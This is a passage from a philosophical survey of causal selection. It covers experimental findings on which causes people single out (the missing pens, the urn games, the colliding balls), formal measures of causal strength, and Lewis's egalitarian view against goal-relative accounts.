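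This division is too sharp on Woodward's theory, under which explaining an event means showing what would have happened if things had been different. If the parents hear only that measles killed their child, they may conclude that the child would have lived without it. In the imagined district this is probably false, because a malnourished child who escapes measles still has an 87 per cent chance of catching one of the other nine infections. Mentioning malnutrition corrects this mistake, so the parents learn more about this death as well as about others.

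That is a good reason to include facts about stability in an explanation, but a weaker reason to call the more stable condition *the* cause, since a doctor could also say that measles killed the child and that another infection probably would have too.

The more stable cause is not always the one we want, either. According to Franklin-Hall, historians think a European war would probably have broken out even without the assassination that triggered the First World War. The assassination therefore does little to explain why there was a war at all, which is better explained by conditions that would have led to war in many other ways. But it helps explain why the war began in the summer of 1914, which a condition that would have produced a war sooner or later cannot explain on its own.

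## Which causes people pick in experiments

Philosophers who propose criteria for selecting causes mostly rely on their own sense of which answer sounds right. Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked other people which cause they would pick, and some philosophers now do the same. Typically they describe an event with two causes and change one detail, such as how rare a cause was or whether the event needed both. If people choose causes capriciously, as Mill thought, these changes should not shift their answers in any consistent direction.

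### The missing pens

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser ran the best-known of these experiments in 2008. They gave 18 undergraduates a story about the receptionist of a philosophy department, who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice the assistants take pens and so do the professors, despite her repeated emails. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to take an important message, but no pens are left. The students rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem. On average, they agreed that Professor Smith had and disagreed that the assistant had.

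If either the professor or the assistant had left a pen on the desk, there would have been no problem. Professors in the story also take pens as regularly as assistants do, so the professor's act was abnormal only in that it broke a rule. Eighteen students is a very small sample, but Bebb and Beebee list more than a dozen later studies that confirm the result, many with different stories, and count it among the most robust findings in experimental philosophy.

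Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe several variations. When professors were also allowed to take pens, people were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In another version, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always did. The assistant's act was now the rare one, yet people still tended to blame the shortage on the professor. In a third study, about abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral views gave opposing answers about what the people in the stories had caused. Both groups seem to have followed the same pattern and disagreed only about which acts were wrong.

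How people rate one cause also depends on how normal the other cause was. In a 2015 experiment by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough. The coin lands heads and the dice show a double six. In one version the total had to be more than 2, which happens 35 times in 36. In the other it had to be more than 11, which happens once in 36. People gave the coin less credit for the win when the dice target was harder, although the coin did the same thing in both versions. When either heads or a high enough total was sufficient to win, the dice target didn't affect how people rated the coin.

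### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues proposed a formula that fits all these patterns. They suppose that people judge a cause by imagining how things might have gone, and that they imagine normal possibilities more often than abnormal ones. When people imagine the cause absent, they check whether the effect would have been absent too, which tests whether the cause was *necessary*. When they imagine it present, they check whether it would have produced the effect even if other conditions had varied, which tests whether it was *sufficient*. The strength of a cause C is then

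P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

Here P stands for how readily people imagine C absent or present. Icard and colleagues assume that people imagine C more readily when it is frequent and when it conforms to a rule. Where only frequency matters, we can read P as an ordinary probability.

Suppose C and another cause, A, both occurred. In a conjunctive structure, C has a necessity of 1, because the effect would not have happened without it. Its sufficiency is P(A), because C produces the effect only when A is present. In a disjunctive structure, C has a necessity of 0, because A would have produced the effect anyway, and a sufficiency of 1. If C is rare (probability 0.1) and A is common (probability 0.9), the scores are as follows.

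| Structure | Strength of the rare cause, C | Strength of the common cause, A |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Disjunctive | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The rare cause is much stronger than the common one when the effect needs both causes, and much weaker when either is enough. The formula also gives the result about Alex's coin. When Alex needs both successes, the coin's score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 35/36, or about 0.99, with the easy dice target, but only about 0.51 with the hard one. When either success is enough, the coin's score is 0.5 with both targets.

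Icard and colleagues designed the measure to fit findings they already knew, so these successes are weak evidence for it. But the measure also implied that in disjunctive structures, people should rate a cause *lower* when it is abnormal. As far as they knew, nobody had suggested this before. They tested it in two online experiments, each with 480 American participants. After they excluded people who failed questions about the story, 426 remained in the first and 370 in the second.

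Each participant in the first experiment read one of four stories about two people, Suzy and Billy. In one story, both enter a room with a motion detector. Depending on the version, the detector goes off if it senses one person or only if it senses two, and Billy either has permission to be there or doesn't. Suzy always follows the rules. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Billy caused the motion detector to go off. The second experiment used new stories in which the cause was rare instead of forbidden.

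| Why the cause was abnormal | Structure | Average rating when abnormal | Average rating when normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule | Conjunctive | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| It broke a rule | Disjunctive | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| It was rare | Conjunctive | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| It was rare | Disjunctive | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The ratings reversed as predicted, for broken rules as well as for rare events. A general habit of picking out whatever is unusual, roughly what Hart and Honoré's account would suggest, cannot explain this reversal.

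The sizes of the effects fit less well. According to the formula, making C less normal should lower its score in a disjunctive structure at least as much as it raises the score in a conjunctive one. If Billy's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while Suzy's stays at 0.9, his score rises only from 0.91 to 0.99 when the effect needs both of them, but drops from 0.9 to 0.1 when either is enough. In the ratings, the conjunctive effect was larger, with rule-breaking raising them by 2.24 points in the conjunctive stories and lowering them by 0.93 in the disjunctive ones. This doesn't refute Icard and colleagues, because they claim to predict only the direction of each change, and equal steps on the seven-point rating scale may not match equal steps in the score. Still, it suggests that something else adds to the effect in the conjunctive stories.

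### Balls that collide

Most early experiments used stories about people, who had often done something wrong. In *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) asked the same questions about the animations mentioned earlier, in which barriers may stop two balls heading for a third. One ball gets past with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Participants learn beforehand which rule decides whether the third ball goes through a gate: both of the other balls must get past, at least one must, or exactly one must.

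Participants then chose which of two "because" statements, one about each ball, better described what had happened. The study's analysis file, *Read and structure data*, contains the answers of 50 people for each of six cases. All of them had answered at least 28 of 30 practice questions correctly. A ball did something unusual if it normally gets blocked but got past, or normally gets past but was blocked. The last column gives the approximate predictions of Icard and colleagues' measure, using the one constant that the researchers fitted to turn scores into percentages.

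| The third ball needs | What the other balls did | Chose the ball that did something unusual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both got past | 96% | 83% |
| Exactly one | Both got past | 94% | 83% |
| Exactly one | Neither got past | 92% | 83% |
| At least one | Neither got past | 88% | 83% |
| At least one | Both got past | 22% | 17% |
| Both | Neither got past | 46% | 17% |

People's choices in these cases do not seem capricious. In the top four cases, changing either ball alone would have changed what the third ball did, and nearly everyone chose the unusual event. In the fifth case, either ball alone was enough to produce the outcome, and most people chose the normal event.

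The last case does not fit the measure's prediction. The third ball needed both of the others to get past, and neither did, so either stoppage alone was enough to keep it out. The measure gives the usual stoppage a score of 0.8 and the unusual one 0.2, and predicts that about five people in six would pick the usual one. In the experiment, 27 people picked it and 23 picked the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who picked the usual stoppage is 39 to 68 per cent, which is below the prediction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The participants had to choose one of the two statements, so they may have had no preference. Either way, a rule that works when people explain why something happened did not work in a similar case where they explained why something did not happen.

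### Imagining other draws from the urns

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, also think that people imagine alternatives, specifically ones that are both likely and close to what actually happened. On their theory, people judge C to be a cause of E to the extent that C makes a difference to E across all these alternatives, instead of checking for necessity and sufficiency separately. In simple cases, this amounts to the correlation between C and E.

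The theory has one adjustable number, called stability. It is the probability that people keep a condition as it actually was when they imagine an alternative. Otherwise, they let the condition vary according to how likely each possibility was beforehand.

In their example, Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if both balls are coloured. In the first box one ball in ten is green, and in the second four in ten are blue. She draws a green ball and a blue ball, and wins. If the stability is 0.5, people imagine her drawing green in 55 per cent of the alternative rounds (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), drawing blue in 70 per cent, and winning in 38.5 per cent. Across these rounds the correlation with winning is about 0.72 for green and 0.52 for blue, so the green ball counts as more of a cause. In Quillien and Lucas's own experiments, a stability of 0.73 fitted best.

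With two causes, this theory and Icard and colleagues' measure usually favour the same one, so Quillien and Lucas designed games with more causes. In the first, a player draws from four urns and needs at least three coloured balls. Two urns contain one coloured ball in ten, and the other two contain nine in ten. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary. The necessity part of Icard and colleagues' formula is then zero, and the formula predicts higher ratings for the likelier draws. But the 37 participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 out of 9 on average and the likely ones 5.35.

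The next game had three urns of 20 balls each, and the player needed at least two coloured balls to win. Participants played ten rounds themselves and then saw a round that someone else had won. For each urn, they rated how far they agreed that this player won because he drew a coloured ball from it. In one group, 275 people saw him draw three coloured balls. In the other, 267 people saw him draw a black ball from the urn with nearly all coloured balls and win with coloured balls from the other two. The averages below come from the 191 and 197 people in these groups who answered simple questions about the probabilities correctly. Including everyone else hardly changed the averages.

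| Coloured balls in the urn | Rating when all three draws were coloured | Rating when the likeliest draw failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5.52 | 7.65 |
| 10 in 20 | 6.52 | 6.36 |
| 19 in 20 | 5.12 | not asked |

People in the first group favoured the middle draw over both the rarest and the likeliest. Quillien and Lucas explain that in most of the rounds people imagine, the likeliest draw succeeds and the rarest often fails, so winning depends on the middle one. If people imagine each draw as often as it really occurs, Icard and colleagues' measure gives the three draws about 0.05, 0.48 and 0.49, in the order of the table. That puts the rarest draw far below the likeliest, but people rated the rarest slightly higher.

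In the second group, the likely draw had failed. People who imagine alternatives close to what happened will often imagine it failing, and in those cases the player needs the unlikely draw to win. As this predicts, the preference reversed. Both groups had the same urns and rules, so participants' memory of which urn mattered most when they played can't explain the reversal.

In Quillien and Lucas's third game, their theory predicted people's ratings less well than Icard and colleagues' measure. The player needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball to win. One urn held 95 per cent orange balls, another 90 per cent purple and a third 5 per cent purple. When all three draws succeeded, the 545 participants rated the orange draw highest as a cause (7.44) and the unlikely purple draw lowest (4.11). When the likely purple draw failed, they rated the unlikely one at 7.57 and the orange draw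 at 6.95. Both theories put the causes in the right order within each version, but Icard and colleagues' measure also predicted how the ratings compared between versions. Its scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.98, against 0.80 for Quillien and Lucas's theory.

The fourth game resembled pinball. A flipper at the top sends a ball left or right, and a second flipper on that side then sends it into a bucket or off the screen. In each clip that the 357 participants rated, the top flipper sent the ball to a side where it fell into the bucket. People gave the top flipper an average rating of 7.11 when the flipper on the other side pointed away from its bucket, so that the ball would have missed, and 4.95 when that flipper pointed towards its bucket. The ball never touched the flipper on the other side, so this difference is hard to explain if people judge causes only by tracing forces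 from one object to the next.

People also gave slightly higher ratings (6.10 against 5.91) when the unused flipper *usually* pointed away from its bucket, whichever way it was pointing at the time. Quillien and Lucas had predicted this. Their theory is more accurate here than the rival one, though an effect this small would rarely change which cause somebody names.

### Newer results

A study by Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, varied the probabilities of two causes over a wide range, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared a rare cause with a common one. In conjunctive cases, people rated a cause higher when it was rarer and the other cause was more common. In disjunctive cases, as Quillien and Lucas describe the results, a cause got high ratings if it was likely and the other one was unlikely. According to Icard and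 colleagues' formula, the other cause's probability should make no difference in disjunctive cases, and it made none in the earlier experiment with Alex's coin. Quillien and Lucas's theory implies Morris and colleagues' result, because a cause that can produce the effect alone correlates better with it when the alternative is rarely present.

Participants in all these experiments judged one cause at a time. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, repeated the three-urn game with 356 people and also asked about pairs of causes, for instance whether the player won because he drew coloured balls from urns A and B. For single draws they found the earlier pattern again, with the middle urn ranked highest and no clear difference between the other two.

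People clearly preferred the middle urn paired with the likely urn to the middle urn paired with the unlikely one. Most wins in this game involve coloured balls from the middle and likely urns. If people had rated a pair by adding or averaging its members, they would have rated the two pairs equally. They therefore seem to judge a pair as a single candidate, and both theories predict the preference if they treat pairs that way too. Quillien and Lucas's theory fitted the whole set of answers better, though the rival theory fitted the answers about pairs better.

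In a second experiment, Konuk and colleagues found patterns that neither theory explains, particularly when people explained failures to win. The case of the two blocked balls poses a similar problem. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) examined a more realistic situation, in which causes only made their effects more likely and some causes acted through others. A new model, which also describes the mental steps people take, did as well as the leading models, but all of them failed in some respect.

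### Whether people hear "cause" as "responsible"

The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann objected that participants may not be answering the question the experimenters meant to ask. Participants may take "Professor Smith caused the problem" to mean that the professor is responsible for it. If so, they can sensibly agree with the statement about the professor and disagree with the one about the assistant, but their answers reveal little about which conditions they regard as causes. *Following the FAD* draws on a similar view, that everyday causal statements are closely tied to judgements of responsibility, and argues that this view can repair theories based on normality where they fail to match people's answers.

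Some evidence supports the objection. *The good, the bad, and the timely* examined effects that an agent neither intended nor foresaw. People were less willing to say that the agent caused the effect if they thought it bad than if they thought it neutral or good. Whether an outcome is bad doesn't change how the act led to it, but it may well affect whether we hold somebody responsible for an accident. One of Icard and colleagues' stories also supports the objection. Most of their stories about broken rules ended badly, but in this one the wrongdoing helped to start a car. In the conjunctive version, breaking the rule still raised the ratings, but by less than in the other stories. They suggest that people may also be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good outcome.

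The reversal in disjunctive structures is harder to explain in terms of responsibility. People were less willing to call Billy the cause when he broke the rule by being in the room than when he had permission to be there. He may deserve less blame for setting off the detector if Suzy's presence would have set it off anyway, but it is odd to think that he deserves less blame when he wasn't allowed in the room than when he was.

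The collisions showed the same patterns as the stories about people, which also counts against the objection, since nobody holds a ball responsible for getting past a barrier. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues used videos in four experiments to ask about outcomes that had not happened yet, for which it would be strange to blame anyone. People again tended to pick whatever violated a norm as the cause, and the effect did not depend mainly on whether they saw the objects as agents.

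But the balls in the collision experiments did something rare without breaking a rule. Samland and Waldmann favor separate explanations for the effects of frequencies and of rules, so they can accept the collision results and still say that the students who read about Professor Smith were thinking about responsibility. The best evidence against this view is the reversal in the stories about Billy, because he did break a rule. The reversal shows that responsibility is not the whole explanation. Responsibility may still be part of it, and might also be why a broken rule has such a large effect in conjunctive stories.

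People are more willing to say that an action caused an outcome if the agent intended it. This may be because an intended action is more closely connected with its outcome, in that it would often still produce the outcome if circumstances were slightly different, rather than because people are judging responsibility. Quillien and Lucas imagine a boy who breaks a vase by kicking a ball. If he meant to break it, he would have adjusted his aim to where the vase stood, so his kick would still have broken it in many other positions. If he broke it by accident, a small change in the vase's position might have saved it.

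### How regular the choices are

Together, the experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people select causes erratically. Researchers who know how probable two causes were, whether either broke a rule, and how they combined can usually predict which one most people will favour. Researchers predicted both the reversal in disjunctive structures and the preference for the middle urn before anyone had looked for them.

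Normality also does not always influence which cause people pick. Woodward reports unpublished experiments by Patricia Cheng and colleagues on collisions in which one object produces the effect before another can, as when Suzy's rock reaches the bottle ahead of Billy's. People gave the top rating to the object that got there first and zero to the other, regardless of how often each object usually produced the effect. Frequencies apparently affect people's answers only when they think both candidate causes contributed.

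Listeners seem to rely on these patterns. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) found that people can infer from an explanation how normal the cause was. If a friend says that the fire started because of the match, and you know that it needed both a match and dry leaves, you may conclude that matches are rarer there than dry leaves. You could not learn this if your friend had picked a cause at random.

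But most of these regularities are averages, which don't tell us how a particular person will answer. In Icard and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of the ratings was mostly close to 2 on a seven-point scale, so many people must have given the abnormal cause a low rating even where the average was high. In the clearest case with the colliding balls, 48 of 50 people agreed, but they chose between only two statements, so their answers don't show how strong each person's preference was.

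People's judgements can also follow a consistent pattern and still be mistaken. Almost everyone sees two equal lines as unequal if the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. Bebb and Beebee observe that egalitarians could explain causal selection similarly, as the result of a psychological mechanism that leads people to deny that some genuine causes are causes. Alternatively, egalitarians could say that people know the assistant helped to cause the shortage of pens, but think it misleading to say so when a professor has just broken the rules. A low rating for the assistant is compatible with both explanations, although they attribute different beliefs to the person who gives it.

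## Whether selection reflects the world or the enquirer

Experiments can show which causes people pick, but not whether the conditions they pass over are also causes. David Lewis thought they were, and his theory of causation leaves selection out.

### Lewis's causal histories

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, started from David Hume's remark that if the cause had not existed, the effect would not have existed either. One event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and a cause is anything linked to the effect by a chain of such dependences. This definition doesn't mention rules, frequencies or anybody's interests. Lewis knew that people often call one cause "the" cause and treat the rest as less important. They may pick causes that are abnormal, under human control, or good or bad in their view, or just the ones they want to talk about. He called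 these habits "principles of invidious discrimination" and said that he had nothing to say about them.

Lewis knew the rival view. According to *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation* (Beebee, 2022), he attended Hart's lectures at Oxford as a visiting student and later read at least part of *Causation in the Law*. By then he had already proposed a counterfactual definition of causation, in a 1958 essay for an introductory philosophy course. He wrote two more short papers on causation over the next few years, paying less and less attention to the differences between "A caused B", "A was a cause of B" and "A was the cause of B".

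Lewis discusses how people select causes in *Causal Explanation*, where his main thesis is that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Suppose one person blames a car crash on a bald tyre, another on the driver's drunkenness and a third on the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. They can agree about the whole history of the crash and disagree only about which part matters most for some enquiry. The history also has parts that hardly anyone would mention, such as the birth of the driver's grandmother. It would be strange to say that the availability of petrol was a cause of the crash, but Lewis thinks it would not be false.

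He also objects to Mill's view that, strictly speaking, only the whole set of conditions is the cause. If one set of conditions a minute before the crash was enough to produce it, so was another set a second before. Someone who insists on naming a whole set therefore still has to choose which one.

Lewis thinks some explanations are better than others. An explanation may be false, contain too little information, repeat what the listener already knows or cover a part of the causal history that doesn't interest them. But a description of Melbourne's rail and tram network can have the same faults, so he denies that explanation needs a special theory of what makes it suit an audience. The audience's interests affect only which question to answer. If someone hopes to hear that the CIA was behind an event and it wasn't, a good explanation includes the fact that it wasn't.

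### The plant and the Queen

Bebb and Beebee discuss a case that is awkward for Lewis's view. Jon goes on holiday, and his neighbour Jack promises to water his houseplant on Wednesday. Jack forgets and watches television. The Queen, who has never heard of Jon, also spends the day watching television. The plant dies, but it would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it. Yet philosophers often claim that, intuitively, Jack's failure to water the plant was a cause of its death and the Queen's was not.

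The case bears on two theses, which Bebb and Beebee separate:

- Our ordinary concept of causation is egalitarian, meaning that it does not select among the conditions on which an effect depends.
- Causation is a natural relation, meaning that it holds independently of our interests, enquiries and conversations.

If people judge that only Jack's failure was a cause, and they are right, the ordinary concept of causation is not egalitarian, because the plant's death depended on both failures. The second thesis is then doubtful too, provided that causation is whatever the ordinary concept picks out. Suppose the Queen had made the promise instead of Jack. Both could have spent Wednesday exactly as they did, and the plant would have died in the same way, but people would say that the Queen's failure killed it, so the cause of death would depend on who had promised.

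One can give up the first thesis and keep the second by saying that philosophers and scientists need a different concept from the ordinary one. For instance, a court may want to know what harm followed from a defendant's negligence before it decides whether the defendant was culpable.

But even if the promise does matter, it doesn't follow that the enquirer decides what caused the death, because the promise is a fact about Jack and Jon that a stranger could discover. If another neighbour had a key to Jon's house but had promised nothing, an enquirer who disliked him could not turn his failure to water the plant into a broken promise. The Venusians who blame a forest fire on oxygen, by contrast, bring their own standard of what is normal. Bebb and Beebee hold that causation isn't a natural relation if it depends on either promises or an enquirer's standards, but only the Venusians' choice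 depends on who is asking.

### Two egalitarian defences

Egalitarians can treat the Queen's case like that of the assistant who took a pen, and say that calling her failure to water the plant a cause would be misleading but not false. If a driver who needs petrol asks for the nearest station and you name one you know is closed, your answer is true but misleading. Similarly, saying that the Queen's failure caused the plant's death suggests that she should have watered it.

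Many experiments can't test this defence because of how their questions are worded. Asking for "the primary cause", or making people choose between two answers, invites them to name the most important cause. Even when experimenters ask about each person separately, as in the story about the missing pens, participants can't answer that the assistant was a cause but did nothing wrong.

Bebb and Beebee describe some better tests, but the results conflict. In 2015, Randolph Clarke and colleagues asked whether each of two drivers was "one of the causes" of a collision. Telling some participants beforehand that it had many causes made no difference. People still favoured the driver who had run a red light, though 38 per cent agreed at least slightly that the other driver was a cause. In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deleted some emails because two people had logged on, one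 of them against the rules. When participants could answer that the emails were deleted because both had logged on, over 90 per cent did.

Knobe and Fraser tested the defence most directly. They described a conversation in which mentioning the person who broke a rule would be irrelevant, and asked what a witness should say and what the witness believed. Participants thought it appropriate for the witness to name the person who had kept to the rules, but were much less inclined to say that the witness believed this person was the cause. This result counts against the defence, but the study was very small.

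The other egalitarian defence is that people believe what they say but are mistaken. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues suggest that when we want to blame someone, we exaggerate that person's part in what happened. It is hard to show that this is a bias without assuming that the egalitarian view is true. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people mainly consider normal alternatives, and that this is a sensible way to find out where to intervene. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer agree that people think this way but call it a bias, because relying on whatever comes easily to mind leads to errors elsewhere, for example about probabilities. Psychologists could therefore discover exactly how people select causes without settling whether they do it correctly.

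An experiment by Samland and Waldmann gives egalitarians some support. A gardener has two chemicals that can kill plants when used together. He allows his assistants to use one and forbids the other. Alex sprays the permitted chemical, Benni sprays the forbidden one, and the plants dry up. People who read this description rated Benni's spraying as more of a cause than Alex's. Another group saw slides of what happened to plants with neither chemical, with each one alone and with both, and rated the two about equally. Bebb and Beebee argue that one group must have been wrong, since both were judging the same situation. If so, opponents of the egalitarian view also have to say that many people make mistakes about causes.

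### Different words for causes

Our judgments may also depend on wording. Swanson, in *The Language of Causation*, distinguishes four ways to report that a fall broke a vase: it caused the breaking, it was the cause, it was a cause, or it was causally relevant. Saying that the Queen's failure *caused* the plant's death sounds absurd, but saying that it was *causally relevant* sounds less so. An egalitarian can take this as a sign that we object to the wording and not to the claim that the death depended on her. But Bebb and Beebee regard "causally relevant factor" as a technical term, so people's willingness to use it may reveal little about their ordinary concept of causation.

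According to contextualists such as Peter Menzies, the conversation can also affect whether a causal statement is *true*. Bebb and Beebee imagine an assassin who gives her victim 25 milligrams of a poison when 20 would have been enough. In court, it is true that this dose caused the death. But the assassin, annoyed at having wasted poison, may tell herself that it didn't, because the victim would have died from a little less. If the same sentence can be true in court and false in her thoughts, its truth depends partly on what people are considering. In *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (2015), Montminy and Russo reject this view and answer four arguments Schaffer gave for it.

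Schaffer's contrasts allow a compromise. Giving 25 milligrams rather than none caused the victim to die rather than survive, whereas giving 25 rather than 20 did not. Both facts hold whatever people are discussing, and the conversation only determines which one the short sentence is about. But this doesn't help with the plant, because Jack and the Queen have the same alternative, which is to water it.

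### More than one causal question

Woodward thinks it is a mistake to look for a single concept of causation that either includes selection or excludes it. People ask several kinds of question about the same causes. A doctor may want to know how likely a poison is to kill someone who swallows it, which doesn't depend on how often people swallow it. Someone studying racial discrimination may want to know how much of an effect comes about by one particular route. Others want to know which of several causes to single out. Frequencies and rules matter for that question, but it doesn't follow that they matter for the others.

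He therefore agrees with Lewis that many causal judgements don't involve selection, but denies that one egalitarian concept underlies them all. He also thinks selection is systematic enough to be worth studying. On his view, the two groups in the gardening experiment need not disagree. Those who saw the slides may have been judging what the chemicals do, while those who read the story were picking out what had gone wrong.

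If selecting a cause answers a question, we need to know which one. Woodward examines several possibilities.

### Where to intervene

People may select the cause that would be best to change. Suppose a fire in a wood needs both dry leaves and a lit match. The wood has dry leaves on nine days in ten and, independently, a lit match on one day in ten.

| Intervention | Chance of a fire on a given day |
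|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9% |
| Make sure there is a lit match | 90% |
| Make sure there are dry leaves | 10% |
| Remove any lit match | 0% |
| Remove any dry leaves | 0% |

Someone who wants to start a fire does better to supply the match than the leaves, while someone who wants to prevent one can remove either. The match is therefore the better target overall, which would explain why people select it as the cause. When either of two diseases can kill, the argument favours the common one, because preventing it saves more lives and either disease would serve someone who wanted to cause a death.

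Rules can also affect where it is best to intervene. The receptionist's best plan is to stop professors from taking pens, since the assistants are allowed to take them. Likewise, getting neighbours to keep their promises makes more sense than asking the Queen to water houseplants.

The argument about the match works only for someone who might want to start a fire. A fire officer who only wants to prevent fires has no reason, on these figures, to name the match instead of the leaves. Rare causes are also not always easy to change. Lightning is rare, but nobody can produce or prevent it at will. Woodward suggests testing whether people are less likely to select lightning as the cause because they can't control it.

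The animation in which barriers stopped both balls is a harder problem. Removing the usual stoppage would more often have changed what happened, yet viewers divided almost evenly over which stoppage to name. Woodward replies that perhaps they were looking for a way to *reproduce* the result, in which case blocking either ball would work. But by that reasoning, they should also have divided evenly when one ball was enough and both got past, and they didn't. Neither wanting to change the result nor wanting to reproduce it explains the viewers' answers in both cases.

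### The likeliest source

Patricia Cheng has suggested that people treat selection as a problem of attribution. Suppose a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases would produce, but can't have both. If 90 people in 1,000 have one disease and 10 have the other, a doctor who knows nothing else should attribute the symptoms to the more common disease, which is nine times as likely. This matches people's preference for the common cause when either cause is enough to produce the effect.

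It doesn't apply directly to the match and the leaves, because the fire needed both and we can't attribute it to only one. Woodward describes a way round this, which is that people may think instead about why there is usually no fire. In the wood above, the match is missing on 90 per cent of days and the leaves on only 10 per cent, so the lack of a match is the more likely reason. If people then apply this answer to the day of the fire, they will name the match as the cause.

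This proposal is odd because the people in the experiments already know that both causes were present, so they have nothing to infer. Woodward admits that this is puzzling, but points out that the intervention account is similar, since on that account people also judge one fire by thinking about others. The proposal also seems to give the wrong answer about the two blocked balls, because it favours the usual stoppage.

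### What the listener needs to know

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* combines an egalitarian view of causation with selective explanations. "The house burned because its roof was thatched" is true if the thatch was one of the causes. But a true explanation is better the more it helps the listener make good decisions.

In its main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, whose roof is also thatched, asks Alice why the house burned down. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them can lead to fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely and has to decide whether to replace his roof.

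| What a fire needs | Value to Bob of replacing his roof | Value to Bob of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Thatch | 0 | −1 |
| Drought | 0 | 1 |
| Both thatch and drought | 0 | −1 |
| Either thatch or drought | 0 | −1 |

Alice knows that a fire needs both. If she mentions the thatch, Bob can rule out the second row, and if she mentions the drought, he can rule out the first. The two answers are equally informative, because each removes one of four equally likely possibilities. But after hearing about the thatch, Bob knows that keeping his roof is worth −1. After hearing about the drought, he expects it to be worth (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. The thatch is the more useful cause to mention because hearing about it gives him a stronger reason to do what he ought to do.

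With these numbers, a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof after either answer, and even without asking. The answers lead to different results only because, in the model, people sometimes choose the worse option, and do so more often when the options are close in value. The example is more convincing if replacing a roof unnecessarily is a bigger waste. Suppose keeping it is worth 3 instead of 1 when only drought matters. After hearing about the drought, Bob expects keeping his roof to be worth (3 − 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, so a true explanation leads him to keep a dangerous roof.

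Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener will decide. The account then assumes that the listener wants to be able to control the outcome in general. It models this as a game in which the listener chooses one factor to change and scores a point if the change makes a difference on a day picked at random. In the wood where a fire needs both causes, changing whether there is a match makes a difference only when there are leaves, which is on 90 per cent of days. Changing whether there are leaves makes a difference on only 10 per cent. If either cause were enough, the figures would be reversed, because the match would make a difference only when there were no leaves. On this account, the speaker should therefore mention the rarer cause when both are needed and the more common one when either is enough.

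A listener can also learn from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week. Bob knows that Charlie is cross with him for being late, but not whether Charlie is also cross about the birthday. Alice explains Charlie's mood by telling Bob, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that, so her answer would be a fault on Lewis's list and seems to break Mill's rule that we name what the hearer needs to be told. Yet Bob can work out that he needn't apologise for the birthday, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had mattered.

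Hanson's example of a road death is treated the same way. The physician, the barrister, the carriage-builder and the planner mention different parts of one causal structure because their audiences have different decisions to make. If the physician saw the accident and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's haemorrhages would not help, even though she is a physician.

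### When the goals disagree

These three purposes can favour different causes of the same event. Suppose a house loses its heating whenever the street's electricity fails or a fuse blows, and the street's supply fails far more often. Tonight both have happened. Someone who had to guess why the heating was off would do best to guess a power cut. The householder can fit a better fuse but can't improve the street's supply, so the fuse is the better target for them, while the supply is the better target for the electricity company. A visitor who has noticed that the street lights are out needs to hear about the fuse.

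Woodward makes a similar point with his example of malnutrition. Malnutrition is more common than any particular infection, so the infection scores higher on Icard and colleagues' measure as the cause of a malnourished person's death. He expects that doctors filling in a death certificate would usually choose the infection too. But malnutrition is probably the better target for prevention, so he thinks there are good reasons to select it, even if most people don't.

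This lets us criticise people's choices as well as describe them, but the criticism applies only to people who have the goal in question. An official who uses death certificates to track the spread of measles has good reason to want the infection recorded on them.

### Whether a goal answers Mill

Mill said that people choose a cause to suit their purpose. Woodward adds that once the purpose is set, the facts often determine which choice is correct. Whether this refutes Mill depends on what "arbitrary" means.

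If "arbitrary" means unsystematic, Woodward is right and Mill was wrong to call the choice capricious. If it means that convention settles the choice, neither of them thinks it does. Office rules and promises are conventions, but they are among the facts people consider, and no convention about the word "cause" requires us to blame whoever breaks them. If it means that the choice has no basis in the facts, the householder's fuse is a counterexample, since it would be a mistake to blame the fuse if it hadn't blown. If it means that the choice depends on a purpose, Woodward agrees with Mill.

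They may still disagree about whether the choice has a *scientific* ground. In *Causal Control*, Ross (2015) finds such a ground for the causes of disease in the kind of control they give. If medicine is a science that aims, among other things, to control disease, Mill could reject this only by saying that science is concerned solely with the laws that connect effects with their complete causes. *Causal selection in context* warns that if scientists chose explanatory causes capriciously, this would seem to threaten the integrity of scientific explanation. On Ross's account, scientists do not choose the causes of diseases in this way.

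But nothing in nature requires people to share an aim, and people with different aims need not be wrong about anything. The householder and the electricity company can agree on everything that happened tonight, and on how often fuses blow and power cuts occur, yet still have good reason to name different causes.

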